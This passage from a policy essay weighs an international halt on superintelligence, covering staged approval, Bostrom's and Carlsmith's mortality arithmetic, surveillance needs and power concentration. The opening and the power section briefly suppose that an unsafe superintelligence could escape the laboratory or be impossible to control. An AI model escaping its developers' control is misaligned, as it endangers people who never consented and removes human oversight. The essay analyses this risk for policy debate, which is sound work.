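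Ball is right that safety research needs real systems to study, and MIRI's conditions face the same difficulty. Researchers would have to build their track record on models small or old enough for the treaty to permit, then persuade everyone that their methods would work on much stronger ones. But Ball's argument also creates a problem for his own side. Drug trials are acceptable because a bad drug harms only the volunteers. If people can learn whether a superintelligence is safe only by building one, and an unsafe one could escape the laboratory, the test would also endanger people who hadn't volunteered.

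The most promising compromise is to approve development in small steps. Carlsmith recommends a new decision at each level of capability instead of a single long pause. Researchers would study one generation of models before anyone trained the next. This reduces Ball's problem but does not remove it, since the next generation may behave in ways the last one did not.

Approval would be much harder to organise between countries than within one. Carlsmith notes that a national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors. An international regulator would need staff whom both the American and Chinese governments trusted. If an inspector leaked an American algorithm to China, it could help the secret Chinese projects that the halt was meant to stop.

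### What a halt would cost

The largest loss from a halt may be what people would have gained from safe superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Everyone alive today will eventually die, and a superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares: "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies". According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried was to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

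Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive. He wrote in a discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong that he would not endorse this as a complete moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still finds the paper's conclusion abhorrent. Häggström, who is 58, is among the people Bostrom counts, and he worries that the AI race will kill him before he is 65.

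How long a halt should last depends on how quickly the risk from AI falls during it. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, a reduction of more than 0.1 points is enough. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk by this much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

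Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, based on an average of 40 years left to live, which makes delay look much more harmful than Carlsmith's figure does. For a halt of a few years, Carlsmith's figure is closer to the number of people who would die while waiting. But nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, and a halt during which researchers learned nothing would fail both Bostrom's test and Carlsmith's.

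Carlsmith's arithmetic is also a reason not to require near-certainty of safety before ending a halt. Once the remaining risk is falling very slowly, waiting longer does more harm than it prevents. Officials might wait anyway, since they would probably have the same lopsided incentives as the ethics boards that review vaccine trials.

Tegmark expects a halt to sacrifice little, because companies could still make controllable tools such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Ball fears that a ban would also cover systems that solve hard problems in mathematics and medicine without threatening anyone. He expects regulators to face pressure to block useful AI for other reasons, such as protecting jobs.

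A halt could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That comparison is fair only if someone could control it, which MIRI doubts. Carlsmith worries most about plans that put all advanced AI work into one international project, or rely on one country's military dominance to stop everyone else. He also warns that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states.

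A more complete halt would need more intrusive surveillance. Inspectors can watch large data centres without learning much about ordinary people, but making sure that nobody anywhere was working on better algorithms would require surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself". A halt meant to prevent superintelligence for generations would need most of that surveillance, while one meant to gain a few years can tolerate some hidden research and do without most of it.

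Progress might jump when a halt ended. If developers stopped training large models for five years while algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, one chip in the first new run would do as much as about 180 did before the halt. The stock of chips might have grown too. Developers could then move through several generations of models in a few months, with little time to find problems in one before building the next. Progress on algorithms would probably slow during a halt, so 180 is likely too high. Governments could also make the jump smaller by limiting chip production or by gradually raising the limit on training.
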